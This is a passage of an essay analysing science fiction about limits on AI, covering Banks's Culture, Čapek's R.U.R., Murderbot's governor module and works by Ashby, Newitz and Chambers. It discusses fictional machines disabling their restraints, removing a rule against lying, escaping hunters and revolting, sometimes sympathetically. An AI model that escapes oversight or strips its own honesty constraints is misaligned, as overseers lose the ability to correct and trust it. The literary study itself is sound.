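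Vinge's best answer is that people don't reach superhuman intelligence in one jump. Each improvement makes money or wins battles, and a country that stops early falls behind. That is true, but it makes the position of the ceiling very important. People can have nearly all the profit and still stop if it comes from machines well below the dangerous level, but they will keep trying to break the ceiling if the most profitable machine is always the next one up. Tessier-Ashpool and the soap-opera producers suggest the second case, though a novelist needs characters who want to break the ceiling.

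A ceiling on machines may also push people towards enhancing humans instead. Vinge thought that improving human minds, by linking them to computers or altering their biology, might be an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building an AI from scratch. As one step, he suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. The Hamilton Acts apply to Aj because the police count her as a machine, but they apparently don't apply to the "Brahmins" in "The Little Goddess", genetically engineered children who live twice as long as other people and age half as fast.

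### What a delay is worth

Vinge treats a law that somebody will eventually break as equivalent to no law. Governments don't usually think this way about burglary or smuggling, and an imperfect law can still greatly delay what it bans.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten secret projects a year try to build a forbidden mind and each has a 5% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so the first success would take about two and a half years on average. If the police shut down eight of the ten before they finish, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95², or just under 10% a year, and the average wait rises to about ten years. Police who miss two projects every year would therefore still delay the first success by more than seven years on average.

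The benefit is smaller if the police mostly catch the clumsy projects. If the two that escape are the most skilful, and each carries a 15% risk a year, the combined yearly risk is about 28% and the average wait is only about three and a half years. Turing has probably wiped many foolish AIs, but readers meet the one that was able to hide behind its owners. Neither novel gives figures for how many the police caught, so they are not evidence that a ceiling is useless.

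Monitoring can help even when it doesn't prevent anything, because people who notice a new mind early have more choices than those who discover it after it has rewritten their files. Vinge's argument allows for this. He argued that nobody could prevent superhuman machines, but wrote that people still had the freedom "to establish initial conditions". He compared this to the way small things set off an avalanche, though he added that it might not be clear which nudge was the right one.

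Delaying an AI is most useful if someone acts in the meantime. Wintermute remained locked behind its password for years after Marie-France's death, and the Turing police could have used that time to inspect both of the family's AIs and ask what they were for. Bharat spent its time preparing for a war over water while Generation Threes hid on its servers and an envoy walked through its territory.

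## Iain M. Banks: one society without limits and two with them

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks began his Culture series with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987. The series describes a civilisation where machines have complete freedom and run nearly everything. The Culture's enemies in that first book, the Idirans, keep their computers too limited to be conscious. In *The Algebraist* (2004), which is not a Culture novel, an empire called the Mercatoria has outlawed AIs and tries to kill them all.

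### Life among the Minds

*A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) describes a society of thirty trillion people scattered thinly through the galaxy. Seven or eight humanlike species founded the Culture about nine thousand years earlier, in ships and space habitats that broke away from the states and companies controlling them. It has no money or laws. Most of its people live in artificial habitats, chiefly Orbitals, which are rings about three million kilometres across.

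Robots called drones are roughly as intelligent as people and have the same standing. The Minds, which run the ships and most of the Orbitals, are far more intelligent than either. Ships don't need crews, and Banks says the humans and drones aboard have "a status somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

Even the Culture limits what some machines can do. It keeps its factory computers well below the level at which they might become conscious, so that no conscious being has to do dull work. According to *Excession* (1996), custom also requires anyone who makes a device above a certain level of ability to make it sentient. A machine in the Culture is therefore either a citizen or a tool too simple to be conscious, unlike Asimov's robots, which are highly capable servants that people own.

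### Why Banks left the machines free

Banks doesn't argue directly against restricting conscious machines, but his essay contains reasons for thinking it both wrong and unnecessary.

His moral reason is that restricting machines would exploit them. He objects to markets because they can treat a sentient creature purely as a resource, and he insists that nobody in the Culture exploits machines either. He told Strange Horizons in 2010 that his humanism extended to the rights of AIs and aliens. He added that to become anything like the Culture, people would have to develop AIs "and let them be themselves", which he called a big ask.

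Banks thought it unnecessary to restrict the Culture's AIs because he didn't expect them to want conquest. They are designed to want to live, to experience things and to enjoy understanding them, and a mind like that would find the galaxy interesting as it is. A machine that turned everything into copies of itself would destroy that variety, and Banks thought an AI would consider the idea mad and, worse, boring. If an obsessive replicator did appear, he expected better-rounded machines to alter its software a bit and make friends with it.

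This argument depends on what the machines enjoy, and somebody has to choose that. Other AIs designed nearly all of the Culture's AIs, but the earliest ones must have had human designers. Banks skips that period, when people would have had to decide whether to restrict their first conscious machines. He says only that the Culture's formation was troubled and too complicated to relate. He also concedes that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with their makers, though he thinks good software design could help.

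His confidence about replicators also depends on somebody noticing them in time. To use invented numbers, if a one-kilogram replicator and its copies doubled in number every day, they would weigh more than the Earth after 83 days. The Culture has Minds all over the galaxy to spot them, but a society with only a few advanced machines might miss them.

Banks also makes an argument about life in space that would count against any ban. Self-sufficient ships and habitats are hard for a government to control, and he points out that rebels need to succeed only once, while their rulers have to win every time. Any habitat that broke away could then build a forbidden machine. This resembles Vinge's argument about rivals, except that Banks welcomes the result. That result looks less welcome if a habitat builds a murderous machine, because the people defending themselves against it would then have to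 win every time.

Banks told Strange Horizons that he wasn't terribly interested in debates about AI, since he thought its arrival was almost inevitable and speculation about its character was premature. His essay is better read as an explanation of how the Culture's machines came to be pleasant than as a prediction that real ones would be.

### What still restrains a Mind

Reputation restrains people in many of the ways that laws do elsewhere. A badly behaved person stops getting invitations and finds sarcastic articles about himself on the network. A murderer is offered treatment and given a "slap-drone", which follows him for life to make sure he never kills again. Minds also judge one another, largely by how well they treat the people in their care. An Orbital's Mind has generally earned a good reputation by running a ship.

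The strictest convention is that a Mind should not read a human brain without permission. Any Mind could easily do it, but almost none will, and in *Excession* the other Minds shun a ship called the *Grey Area* because it does. Keeping this rule can be dangerous. The plot of *Look to Windward* (2000) depends on an Orbital's Mind declining to read the thoughts of an agent who has come to take revenge on the Culture.

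Anyone in the Culture can also call a ballot on anything, and each person or machine it affects has one vote. The Culture went to war with the Idirans after such a vote, and the ships and habitats that had voted against the war declared themselves neutral. A single Mind's vote hardly matters among thirty trillion. But the machine that runs an Orbital also handles its communications and information, and usually carries out whatever the voters decide, so it has plenty of influence without extra votes. Passengers on a ship have less say, though Banks remarks that even the most arrogant craft "at least pretend to listen" to their guests' suggestions.

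Only other Minds could force a Mind to do anything. The few Culture AIs that turn out badly can choose between redesign, a smaller role and exile under supervision. This arrangement works as long as most Minds are decent and don't all make the same mistake. Minds don't always agree, and *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) describes a disagreement in *Excession*. One group of Minds wants to approach a mysterious alien object openly, while another wants to use it to trap a militaristic species called the Affront.

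These conventions loosely limit the Minds' autonomy but not their capability. They depend on the Minds' continued support, so they could all fail at once if most Minds lost interest in human welfare.

### In control, kept, or neither

Horza, the main character of *Consider Phlebas*, is a shape-changing mercenary who works for the Idirans. He tells a Culture agent, "You're ruled by your machines," and calls her society an evolutionary dead end. In a passage quoted in SuperSummary's study guide, he predicts that the Minds will one day start thinking how wasteful and inefficient their humans are.

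Some critics partly agree with him. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, observes that all power lies with the Minds, who even invented the Culture's language, Marain, to shape how its speakers think. The essay also discusses one of their failures, in which the Culture secretly tried to reform the caste system of an alien people, the Chelgrians, and set off a civil war that killed billions. It infers that the Minds may be good mainly at control, since they manage people who speak their language and use their drugs but misjudge everyone else. The argument is clever, but a less sinister explanation is that contented people without money worries are probably easier to predict than angry people in a caste system.

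Boucher and McAvan object that the novels make it seem normal for superintelligent systems to govern on everyone's behalf, so that ordinary politics disappears and people resign themselves to paternal guidance.

Other readers see more freedom in the Culture. *The Endless Lives of Iain M. Banks* (2013) calls it a functioning anarchist society, in which Minds work with humans on large problems and governing groups form as needed. Rumpala's *Artificial intelligences and political organization* (2012) also describes its principles as anarchist, but notes that machines handle most of the community's affairs. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *A Political History of the Future* (2018) describes the Culture as radically free, yet governed by AIs that make decisions faster than any citizen could follow. It rejects the critic Paul Kincaid's view that the whole series condemns the Culture, and argues that Banks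 was ultimately on its side. Banks told Strange Horizons much the same, "La Culture: c'est moi", though his love for the Culture doesn't mean that its people are in charge.

People in the Culture don't seem to be in control, because nothing in Banks's essay suggests that they could win a serious dispute with the Minds. But they do have some freedom, so Horza isn't quite right that they are kept like animals. They vote, and they can leave for another civilisation, although they lose the Culture's technology and its agents watch where they go. The Minds also let people take risks that Williamson's humanoids would forbid. In *Consider Phlebas*, a woman named Fal 'Ngeestra falls while climbing a mountain and lies in pain for a day.

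"Guests", Banks's word for a ship's passengers, is probably the best description of the Culture's people. Guests can complain, refuse the food and go home, but they don't own the house. Nearly all of the Culture's people were born in the house, though, and they would have very little power over a host who stopped being kind.

### The Idirans' obedient computers

The Idirans are three-legged warriors whose religion requires them to expand their empire. They regard AI as a threat to the importance of biological life and, according to the TV Tropes page on *Consider Phlebas*, fit their computers with devices that prevent sentience. Horza doesn't share their faith and dislikes their cruelty, but thinks they are at least on the side of life.

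The Idirans want to study a Mind but have refused to build one, so they hire Horza to capture one that is hiding on a dead planet. The mission fails and Horza dies. The Culture recovers the Mind, which later takes his name.

The war lasts 48 years and kills about 851 billion, according to the Culture Wiki, a fan-written encyclopedia that draws on the novel's appendices. The Idirans advance quickly at first, while the Culture retreats and moves some of its artificial worlds out of their way. The Culture then builds enormous numbers of warships and plans better than the Idirans, largely because it has Minds. The Idirans' restriction on computers therefore seriously weakens them, although it's hard to say how much because they have other disadvantages. Their religion obliges them to defend everything they have conquered, which divides their forces, and their powerful allies, the Homomda, make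 a separate peace.

The restriction clearly does hurt the Idirans at the end of the war. The Culture's Minds find a way to lift the constraints on the Idirans' computers, which then upgrade themselves to the level of Minds, and the Idirans can't continue fighting without the computers' consent. They had been using machines with far more potential than they allowed to develop, so an enemy who removed the limit could turn those machines against the war. This wouldn't have worked on computers with no suppressed potential, like the simple ones in the Culture's factories.

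The Idirans could fairly reply that this was what they had feared. Once their computers could think, the computers took the decision about the war away from them. If the Idirans had built Minds at the start, they might have planned better, but those Minds might also have refused to conquer anybody. That refusal would have been good for the galaxy, but it would not have helped the Idirans, because their religion demanded conquest.

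The Culture wasn't sure that it had been right to fight. In Reactor's account of the novel's ending, Perosteck Balveda, the agent who recovers the Mind, goes into storage after the war. She leaves instructions to wake her only when the Culture can prove statistically that the war was justified, because Idiran expansion would probably have caused more deaths than the war did. The proof takes more than four hundred years, and she kills herself a few months after waking. Presumably Minds did the calculation, so the Culture was relying on the machines that had planned the war to judge whether it was justified.

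### The Mercatoria and the Machine War

*The Algebraist* takes place in 4034, when the Mercatoria rules most of the galaxy. Like the empire in *Dune*, it is feudal and treats its ban on thinking machines as a matter of faith. It officially blames AIs for a past conflict, the Machine War, and hunts down those that survived. The survivors deny that they were the aggressors.

An ordinary citizen has no good way to decide between these accounts. Guilty or not, the machines would deny the charge because they want to live, and the Mercatoria would keep repeating it because it uses the danger to justify its own power. The hunt can't settle the matter either, since catching an AI seems to confirm the threat and catching none can be explained by saying the machines are hiding well. The idea that they could be hiding anywhere also gives the government an excuse to search everywhere.

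Fassin Taak, a human scholar, studies the Dwellers, an ancient species that lives inside gas-giant planets and takes little notice of the Mercatoria. The Mercatoria drafts him to find the key to the Dwellers' secret network of wormholes, which allow faster-than-light travel. It doesn't know that he already works as an agent for its enemies, the Beyonders. He does so partly because he objects to the Mercatoria's treatment of AIs.

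The Dwellers turn out to be hiding AIs from the hunters. When a warlord threatens them with antimatter weapons, they devastate his fleet, and that strength may be why nobody from the Mercatoria has insisted on an inspection. They also occupy most of the galaxy's gas giants, so the AIs have plenty of places to hide.

The Dwellers' experience is probably the best evidence for the machines' side of the story, since the AIs among them haven't started another war. But fugitives have good reason to behave well, so the AIs' conduct in hiding doesn't show what they would do if they had power.

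At the end, Taak discovers that one of his lifelong friends is an AI. "One day we'll all be free," he tells it, apparently including himself. The ban is still in force, but Taak has worked out that the Dwellers keep their wormholes at the centres of their planets. If they let other species use the wormholes, the Mercatoria would find it much harder to control who travels where, and therefore harder to hunt machines.

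### One author, several societies

Banks's politics stayed much the same throughout. He described the Culture novels' politics as generally socialist or communitarian, and he disliked religion, greed and inherited rank. The societies in his books differ in their politics as well as in their rules about machines, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the rules.

| Society | How it is organised | Conscious machines |
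|---|---|---|
| The Culture | Anarchist and atheist, without money | Citizens who run nearly everything |
| The Dwellers | Nearly anarchic, with status based on kudos | Hidden from the Mercatoria |
| The Idirans | A religious empire | Prevented by limiting devices |
| The Mercatoria | A feudal hierarchy with an official hatred of AI | Outlawed and hunted |

Both anarchic societies live with conscious machines, and both hierarchies suppress them. A reader therefore can't tell how much of the Idirans' defeat to blame on their computers and how much on their zealotry. Nor do the books show that the Mercatoria would be kinder if it legalised AI, since a tyrant with a loyal Mind could be much worse than one without.

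Banks didn't write about a free and equal society that chose not to build thinking machines, but the Strugatsky brothers did in their Noon Universe. Their example shows that a writer can combine hopes for society similar to Banks's with the opposite rule about machines, though neither combination proves the other wrong.

The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that a government that gains power from a threat is an unreliable source on how serious that threat is. This would apply to the Mercatoria whatever its machines were like. But it gives people a reason to look for better evidence, not to assume they are safe, since the Mercatoria could be lying about the last war and still be right to fear another.

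## Murderbot and other machines that describe their own restraints

Banks mostly shows restrained machines from the outside. Other writers let such machines describe their own restraints, and the machines' accounts often sound like the testimony of slaves. The comparison is as old as the word "robot", which Karel Čapek introduced in his play *R.U.R.* (1920). The word comes from *robota*, Czech for the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. The play's title stands for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that makes artificial workers out of living matter and sells them worldwide.

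### Rossum's robots

In the 1923 English text of Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the engineer who designed the robots wanted the cheapest possible worker, so he left out everything that doesn't help with work, such as feeling happy or wanting to play the piano. A robot costs 150 dollars, fully dressed, and less than a cent an hour to run. When Helena Glory, a visitor who hopes to liberate the robots, mentions that her town council engaged some to sweep the streets, Domin, the general manager, corrects her by saying that the council bought them.

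The robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* have no built-in rule against hurting people. The managers think they don't need one, because a robot wants nothing and so has no reason to rebel. To prove that his typist, Sulla, is a robot, Domin offers to have her cut open, and she doesn't object. But now and then a robot throws down whatever it is holding and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this "Robot's Cramp", blame a mechanical fault and send the robot to the stamping mill. Helena suspects that it is a kind of revolt.

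The company then starts putting back what the engineer left out. Robots that feel no pain keep breaking their fingers in machinery, so Dr Gall, who runs the experimental department, is giving them pain nerves "for industrial reasons". Later Helena persuades him to make some of them more like people, hoping they will hate people less, and he secretly alters what he calls their "irritability". One of the altered robots, Radius, tells her that he doesn't want a master and would like to be master over people. Soon afterwards the robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder. They spare him because he works with his hands, and they order him to work for them.

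While the robots surround the house, the managers argue about whose fault it is. Gall blames his redesign. Busman, who runs the business side, replies that the redesign affected only a few hundred robots, about one in a million, and blames the enormous number of robots the company had sold. Both are partly right, since a few hundred resentful robots could supply the leaders but would have lost without millions of others to follow them. Governments had also armed the robots and used them as soldiers, and one newspaper reports that they have killed more than 700,000 civilians, apparently on their commander's orders. When Alquist asks why they destroyed humanity, Radius tells him to read history.

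The universities had foreseen some of this and petitioned for a limit on production, but the shareholders refused, and armies and manufacturers kept ordering more. Domin plans to prevent another revolt by building a factory in every country, so that robots will speak different languages and hate one another. Some slaveholders similarly mixed captives who had no common language.

### The governor module

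Martha Wells's series *The Murderbot Diaries* began in 2017 and reached its eighth book, *Platform Decay*, in May 2026. A television version started on Apple TV in 2025. The narrator is a SecUnit, a security guard made of machine parts and cloned human tissue, and it privately calls itself Murderbot. In *All Systems Red* (2017), a company rents it to a small team of scientists surveying a planet.

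The company fits every SecUnit with a governor module, which passes on commands and punishes disobedience. The module may also punish a SecUnit for being rude to a client. If a unit goes more than a hundred metres from all its clients, the module will, in Murderbot's words, "fry" it. Murderbot later explains that dead clients don't count, because otherwise a unit could kill one and carry the body around.

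Slocombe and Dennis (2021), in *Enforcing Machine Ethics*, point out that only these part-human "constructs" have governors. Humans have none, and neither do the fully mechanical robots, which never break their programming in the books. The company seems to use governors to protect itself from the constructs' human part.

The company's reasons are commercial. It couldn't easily rent out armed guards if customers thought the guards might shoot them. The customers have little choice anyway, because an expedition needs the company's approval and has to take its equipment. Dr Mensah, the leader of the scientists, logged about ten protests before she accepted Murderbot. Publishers Weekly's review of *All Systems Red* describes the unit as a "corporate profit center" built from cheap parts. The unit also records its clients' conversations, which the company searches for anything it can sell, and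 a guard that could refuse orders might refuse to record them.

Slocombe and Dennis distinguish between thinking of an act, wanting to do it and doing it, and conclude that the governor module interferes only with the last. Their best example is a ComfortUnit, a construct made for sex, in *Artificial Condition* (2018). It wants to kill its owner, Tlacey, who knows this and keeps it anyway because she trusts the module. But the unit hides the words "Please help me" in malware that it sends to Murderbot. The module stops the unit from attacking Tlacey, but not from recruiting somebody who can.

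Engineers have proposed real governors too. Slocombe and Dennis describe one by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, which would check each target an autonomous weapon selected and veto any attack that would break the laws of war. People can verify a small, separate set of rules more easily than the complicated system it supervises, but someone may be able to remove a separate part. Murderbot escaped its governor's control after a software download happened to include the module's specifications. Slocombe and Dennis find it odd that the module allowed this, since it punishes other units for hacking. Wells never fully explains it, although the premise of the series depends on it.

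### Four years without a governor

When *All Systems Red* opens, Murderbot has been free for more than 35,000 hours, or about four years. It says it could have become a mass murderer, but then it discovered it could watch serials on the company's satellites. It still guards people. If anyone finds out it is free, the company will destroy its organic components and cut up the rest for parts.

Fear of discovery explains why Murderbot keeps turning up for work, but it doesn't explain why Murderbot does the work so well. In the first chapter, a huge creature bursts out of the ground and seizes one of the scientists, Dr Bharadwaj. Murderbot pulls her out of its mouth and climbs in to shoot it, losing a fifth of its body. Then it notices that another scientist, Dr Volescu, is too frightened to move. The medical system advises a sedative, but Murderbot shows him its face, asks whether he has children,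 and keeps him talking until they are out of the crater. In the story "Compulsory" (2018), it risks discovery by climbing down a mine shaft to save a worker, although the control system has ordered it to stay put and wait for a safety robot that will arrive too late.

When Murderbot reviews the recordings from the crater, it finds that somebody or something sent its governor an order to abort during the rescue. It assumes this was a glitch, but a rival expedition had tampered with the scientists' systems. With a working governor, Murderbot might have had to leave Bharadwaj to die. The rivals had already murdered another survey team, using SecUnits under their control. Anyone who can send commands to a governor can control the guard it is installed in, so a company that installs one in every guard also makes every guard worth capturing.

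Murderbot once took part in the killing of 57 people at a mine, and it has long feared that it hacked its governor in order to kill them. When it goes back to investigate in *Artificial Condition*, it learns that a competing mine had released malware, which spread to the SecUnits and made them attack everyone. Murderbot's governor was in place during the attack and didn't prevent the killings. The mine's ComfortUnits, which had no weapons and no orders, died trying to stop the massacre. Murderbot broke its next governor so that nobody could make it do such a thing again.

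In these books, a restraint and a decent character can both keep clients alive, but they fail in different ways. The governor can't handle a situation nobody planned for, and an enemy can take it over. A unit with a decent character copes better with surprises, but its clients can't inspect that character. A governor also makes character harder to judge, because a unit that longs to kill its clients and one that never would may behave identically while the module is working.

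Wells chose to write about a SecUnit that readers would like, so it is poor evidence about the others. This becomes a practical question in *Platform Decay*, where another freed SecUnit, called Three, admits that it has been giving the code for disabling governors to every SecUnit it can find, which annoys Murderbot very much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one SecUnit in a hundred would murder people if it could. Freeing a thousand of them would then release ten armed killers. If they all kept their governors, and an enemy had a 1% chance each year of seizing control of them all, the expected number of killers in the first year would also be ten. Whether to free them depends on numbers like these, which Three doesn't know and doesn't seem to have tried to find out.

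### Property in one place, a ward in another

The Corporation Rim, the part of space where the company operates, treats constructs as property. In the television series' first-season finale, the company wipes Murderbot's memory and sends it back to work, and nobody suggests that this is illegal. Such a wipe could destroy a good character as easily as a bad one.

Mensah comes from Preservation, an independent society that dislikes the Rim's customs. At the end of *All Systems Red* she buys Murderbot and plans to take it home, where it could live freely as long as it had a human guardian. Guardianship is far kinder than ownership, and it gives the public somebody to hold responsible. But it treats Murderbot roughly as societies treat children, even though Murderbot regularly saves Mensah's life. Murderbot is grateful but doesn't want anyone else to decide its future, so it slips away on a cargo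 ship.

Murderbot eventually comes to Preservation, and in *Fugitive Telemetry* (2021) the head of station security is wary of it. They reach a truce in which Murderbot promises not to hack the station's private systems. It keeps the promise even while investigating a murder, so it has to question witnesses like an ordinary detective. Once it has proved helpful, she gives it access to the security system. Security had been watching Murderbot, the one machine it knew to be unrestrained, but the killer turns out to be a combat robot working for a corporation and hidden inside the shell of a trusted port robot.

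The promise limits Murderbot's autonomy as a governor would, but Murderbot agreed to it and could break it. A promise like this can restrain only a machine that values something people can withhold, which for Murderbot is the company of Mensah and her friends.

### A shutdown, a debt and a law about bodies

Madeline Ashby's *vN* (2012) has a much cruder safeguard than the governor. A church had humanoid robots built as companions for people left on Earth after the Rapture, and each has a failsafe that shuts it down, often for good, if it sees a human get hurt. A robot can't fight back against an abuser because seeing the person injured would shut it down. Abusers take advantage of this, including people who want robots that look like children.

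The failsafe would also make a robot nearly useless in an emergency. Under Asimov's First Law, a robot would run to help an injured person, but one of Ashby's robots would collapse beside him, and a mugger could disable a robot bodyguard by hitting its owner. Because the failsafe responds to the sight of harm, a robot that wants to survive has a reason to look away. Amy, the novel's young robot protagonist, has a failsafe that doesn't work, and the authorities hunt her because she can defend herself.

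In Annalee Newitz's *Autonomous* (2017), robots are restrained partly by debt. A company that builds an intelligent robot may keep it as an indentured worker for up to ten years to recover the cost, and is then supposed to set it free. Once the law had accepted that beings equal to humans could be indentured, courts agreed that humans could be too. The character Threezed is a young man whose owners have bought and sold him since childhood. Newitz's governments made machines and people equal by reducing people's rights, unlike Banks's Culture, where both are equal and free.

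Paladin, a military robot in the novel, also runs programs that make her feel loyal to her employers. She falls in love with her human partner, Eliasz, and when she gets temporary control of her own mind, she can see the software that has been encouraging her devotion. Eliasz later buys her freedom and they leave for Mars together. Murderbot knew that its governor was an enemy, but Paladin's programs change what she wants, so it is much harder for her to tell which feelings she would have had without them. This probably also makes the programs more effective than punishment, because a guard who loves her employer doesn't try to escape.

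In Becky Chambers's *A Closed and Common Orbit* (2016), AIs can legally run ships, but putting one into a humanlike body is a crime. Lovelace, a ship's AI, has moved into such a body and taken the name Sidra. The body makes her less capable, because she was used to seeing through cameras in every room and now has one pair of eyes. The law therefore most likely exists to let people know when they are talking to a machine, since keeping AIs out of humanlike bodies doesn't limit their intelligence.

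Sidra also has a built-in rule that she may not lie. Each restraint is mild, but together they endanger her, because anyone who asks the right question will learn that she is illegal, and the authorities would destroy her. With a friend's help, she learns enough programming to remove the rule. Her friends are glad, though they can no longer be sure that what she tells them is true.

Sidra's protector, Pepper, is a human who escaped from a factory that bred girls to sort scrap. An AI on an abandoned ship then raised her. Chambers, like Newitz, pairs an enslaved person with an owned machine, and the machine is a far kinder parent to Pepper than the factory was.

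### Are these slave stories?

The scholar Kanta Dihal, in *Enslaved Minds* (2020), argues that people who lived in ease in the past did so by handing their work to an exploited underclass. Building a machine raises a special moral problem when it is given mental faculties, rather than only muscle power. If human slaves were right to rebel, intelligent machines might be right to as well. Dihal compares *R.U.R.*, the film *Blade Runner* (1982) and the novelist Jo Walton's *Thessaly* trilogy (2014–2016) with the history of slave revolts. She also thinks such stories offer a new way to think about human slavery.

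*R.U.R.* fits this reading with little interpretation. Near the end, Domin confesses that he wanted to turn all of mankind into an aristocracy "nourished by millions of mechanical slaves". The idea of artificial slaves is much older than Čapek. Resenha Crítica's review of *AI Narratives*, the collection that contains Dihal's chapter, quotes another contributor, E. R. Truitt, who finds medieval stories in which artificial beings spy, guard borders and serve the powerful as slaves.

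A slave is a person whatever the owner says, but a machine can be wronged only if it has a mind. Fiction can settle whether it does by letting the machine narrate, and a reader who has spent a whole book following Murderbot's thoughts will not doubt that it has one. Murderbot is also an easy case because part of its brain is human tissue. Slocombe and Dennis think the series implies that constructs are enslaved cyborgs. If so, their treatment shows little about machines made entirely of metal and software. Newitz teases readers who rely on this distinction by giving Paladin a human brain that only helps her to recognise faces.

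The critic Jo Lindsay Walton (not the novelist Jo Walton) has a harsher objection. In *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024), Walton asks readers to imagine living near daily massacres while a popular kind of story invites them to sympathise with the weapons. Walton argues that real AI harms people by deepening inequality, extending surveillance and using huge amounts of energy, none of which resembles an angry robot. If people picture the danger as an uprising, they will overlook who is getting hurt and who built the system.

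One of Walton's examples is Hugh Howey's story "Machine Learning" (2018), whose robot narrator says people call what it does machine learning, but "I just call it learning". Howey makes the distinction between the two sound like racist pseudoscience. Walton replies that the distinction is real and that researchers need it to understand how such systems go wrong.

This is a good reason to be careful with robot narrators, but it applies to some stories more than others. *All Systems Red* keeps reminding the reader that a company owns the narrator. Murderbot's clients are in danger because the company cut corners and a competitor wanted something on the planet. A reader could sympathise with Murderbot and still finish the book mainly suspicious of the company that rents it out. Howey's story, by contrast, focuses most of its moral attention on the robot.

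Neither Dihal's argument nor Walton's gives a way to recognise a machine that can be wronged. The managers in *R.U.R.* had a financial reason to call Robot's Cramp a mechanical fault, so their diagnosis deserves suspicion, though it could still have been correct. Gall does better by examining Radius when he begins smashing statues. He pricks him with a needle, describes the stamping mill to him and listens to his heart, which flutters like a frightened person's. Sulla, by contrast, had shown no fear of the dissecting room. The test is crude, but Gall is looking for evidence besides words. That matters because a present-day language model could describe its restraints as movingly as Murderbot does simply because its training text included similar stories.

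In Čapek's play, Gall examined the robot Radius only after making him capable of fear. The Culture's engineers avoid this problem by keeping factory computers too simple to be conscious. The first workers made by Čapek's company were probably that simple too, but the company later made them able to feel pain to save on repairs.

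## What a story can and cannot show about human control

Most of the limits in these books fail. Erewhon repeals its ban, Wintermute gets past the Turing police, and nobody can switch Colossus off. Writers chose these outcomes, often for reasons that have nothing to do with how well safeguards work, so the failures don't show that people couldn't control real thinking machines.

### Why working safeguards go unwritten

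Because a plot needs trouble, fiction tends to give more space to failures of human control than to successes. Hogan and Jones each wrote a whole novel about a machine that nobody could stop, while the Strugatskys gave only scattered details of the Massachusetts Machine, which people switched off in time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishers accept half of the stories in which a limit fails but only 1% of those in which it holds. If limits failed in 10% of the stories writers submitted, they would fail in about 85% of published stories. If they failed in 50% of submissions, they would fail in about 98% of published stories. A reader who notices that nearly every fictional limit fails has therefore learned little about what writers expect, and writers' expectations don't measure how real limits perform.

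Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, made the best-known case against this kind of inference in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, though this may be much more likely than a heroic victory over robot soldiers. Because stories need drama, they leave out some disasters as well as the successes, so a reader who knows that fiction is biased still can't tell which way to correct for it.

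Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that stories don't contain probabilities. A novelist can't say "I don't know", as a forecaster can, and has to pick one future and fill it with detail. He measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Asking whether AIs will put people in capsules, as in the film *The Matrix*, means jumping to "a 100-bit proposition" without the 98 bits of evidence needed to locate it. Starting from a film skips most of the work, which is using those 98 bits to narrow 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities to four.

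Vivid cases also come to mind too easily. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war. Few viewers take this as a prophecy, but Yudkowsky finds that they cite it as they might cite a real war in another country. The film could influence many people. The political scientist Isabella Hermann reports in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Science-Fiction* that in a 2019 survey, 76% of Germans recognised the Terminator's name, more than for any other fictional AI.

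Yudkowsky once caught himself treating a fictional character as evidence. Somebody had cited a character from Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* to show that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about someone who didn't exist.

Avin (2024) writes in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that fiction writers prefer machines with bodies, which are easier to picture than a network or an algorithm, and that nobody holds novelists to account for misleading the public. But Avin doubts this does much harm, because experts who set out to predict the future of AI have also done quite badly.

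### Machines that stand for something else

Hermann has a different objection. In a 2021 article and again in *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* (2024), she argues that fictional AIs often represent oppressive institutions. The 2020 television version of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* replaces the people who run the novel's world government with an AI called Indra. Hermann expects that a new film of Franz Kafka's *The Trial* would likewise turn the court that persecutes Josef K. into an inscrutable AI. In *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020), she reads *Ex Machina*, a film about a robot who escapes from the man who built her, as a story of suppression and deception among people.

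If Hermann is right, someone who studies *Ex Machina* for tips on confining an AI has misread the film. Readers may also overlook existing problems with privacy, copyright and working conditions. Hermann mentions these problems but leaves open whether warnings of an AI takeover distract people from them.

A story can be about people and machines at once. A reader can separate the two by replacing the machine with a person and seeing what no longer works. The court in Kafka's *The Trial* needs no AI, and *R.U.R.* would lose little if its robots were human serfs. But part of "With Folded Hands" is about machines, because Williamson's humanoids don't get tired, disagree or lose elections, as the officials of an overprotective government do. The same is true of "Runaround", in which the robot Speedy circles a selenium pool for hours. A human miner would come back and say that it was dangerous.

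Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, argues that literal readings of fiction do damage and that the idea of AI as a threat to human existence has fictional origins. Heffernan may be right about the history, but an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. Butler's argument about machines and competition, for example, is a good one even though he developed it as a joke.

Some stories also get existing technology wrong in ways that readers are unlikely to notice. Walton compares recent science fiction about AI to a charming, semi-retired expert who hasn't kept up with the field and corrects those who have. In Jeff Hewitt's "The Big Four vs. ORWELL" (2023), a language model contains the complete text of every work its makers gave it. Real models generally don't store their training texts in full, but many people think they do. An author may invent any technology, but an invention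 that matches a common mistake makes the mistake more convincing.

### What one story can establish

Defenders of such fiction usually say it works like a thought experiment. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one to test the belief that heavier bodies fall faster. If the belief were true, the light stone should slow the heavy one, but the pair should also fall faster than either stone because it weighs more. Galileo could tell from reasoning alone that the belief contradicts itself.

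Asimov's poisoned glass of milk on Solaria shows that a robot can obey the First Law and still help a murderer, provided that it doesn't know what is in the glass. This refutes the claim that the First Law makes murder by robot impossible, even if no such robot exists and regardless of how many murderers would think of the trick.

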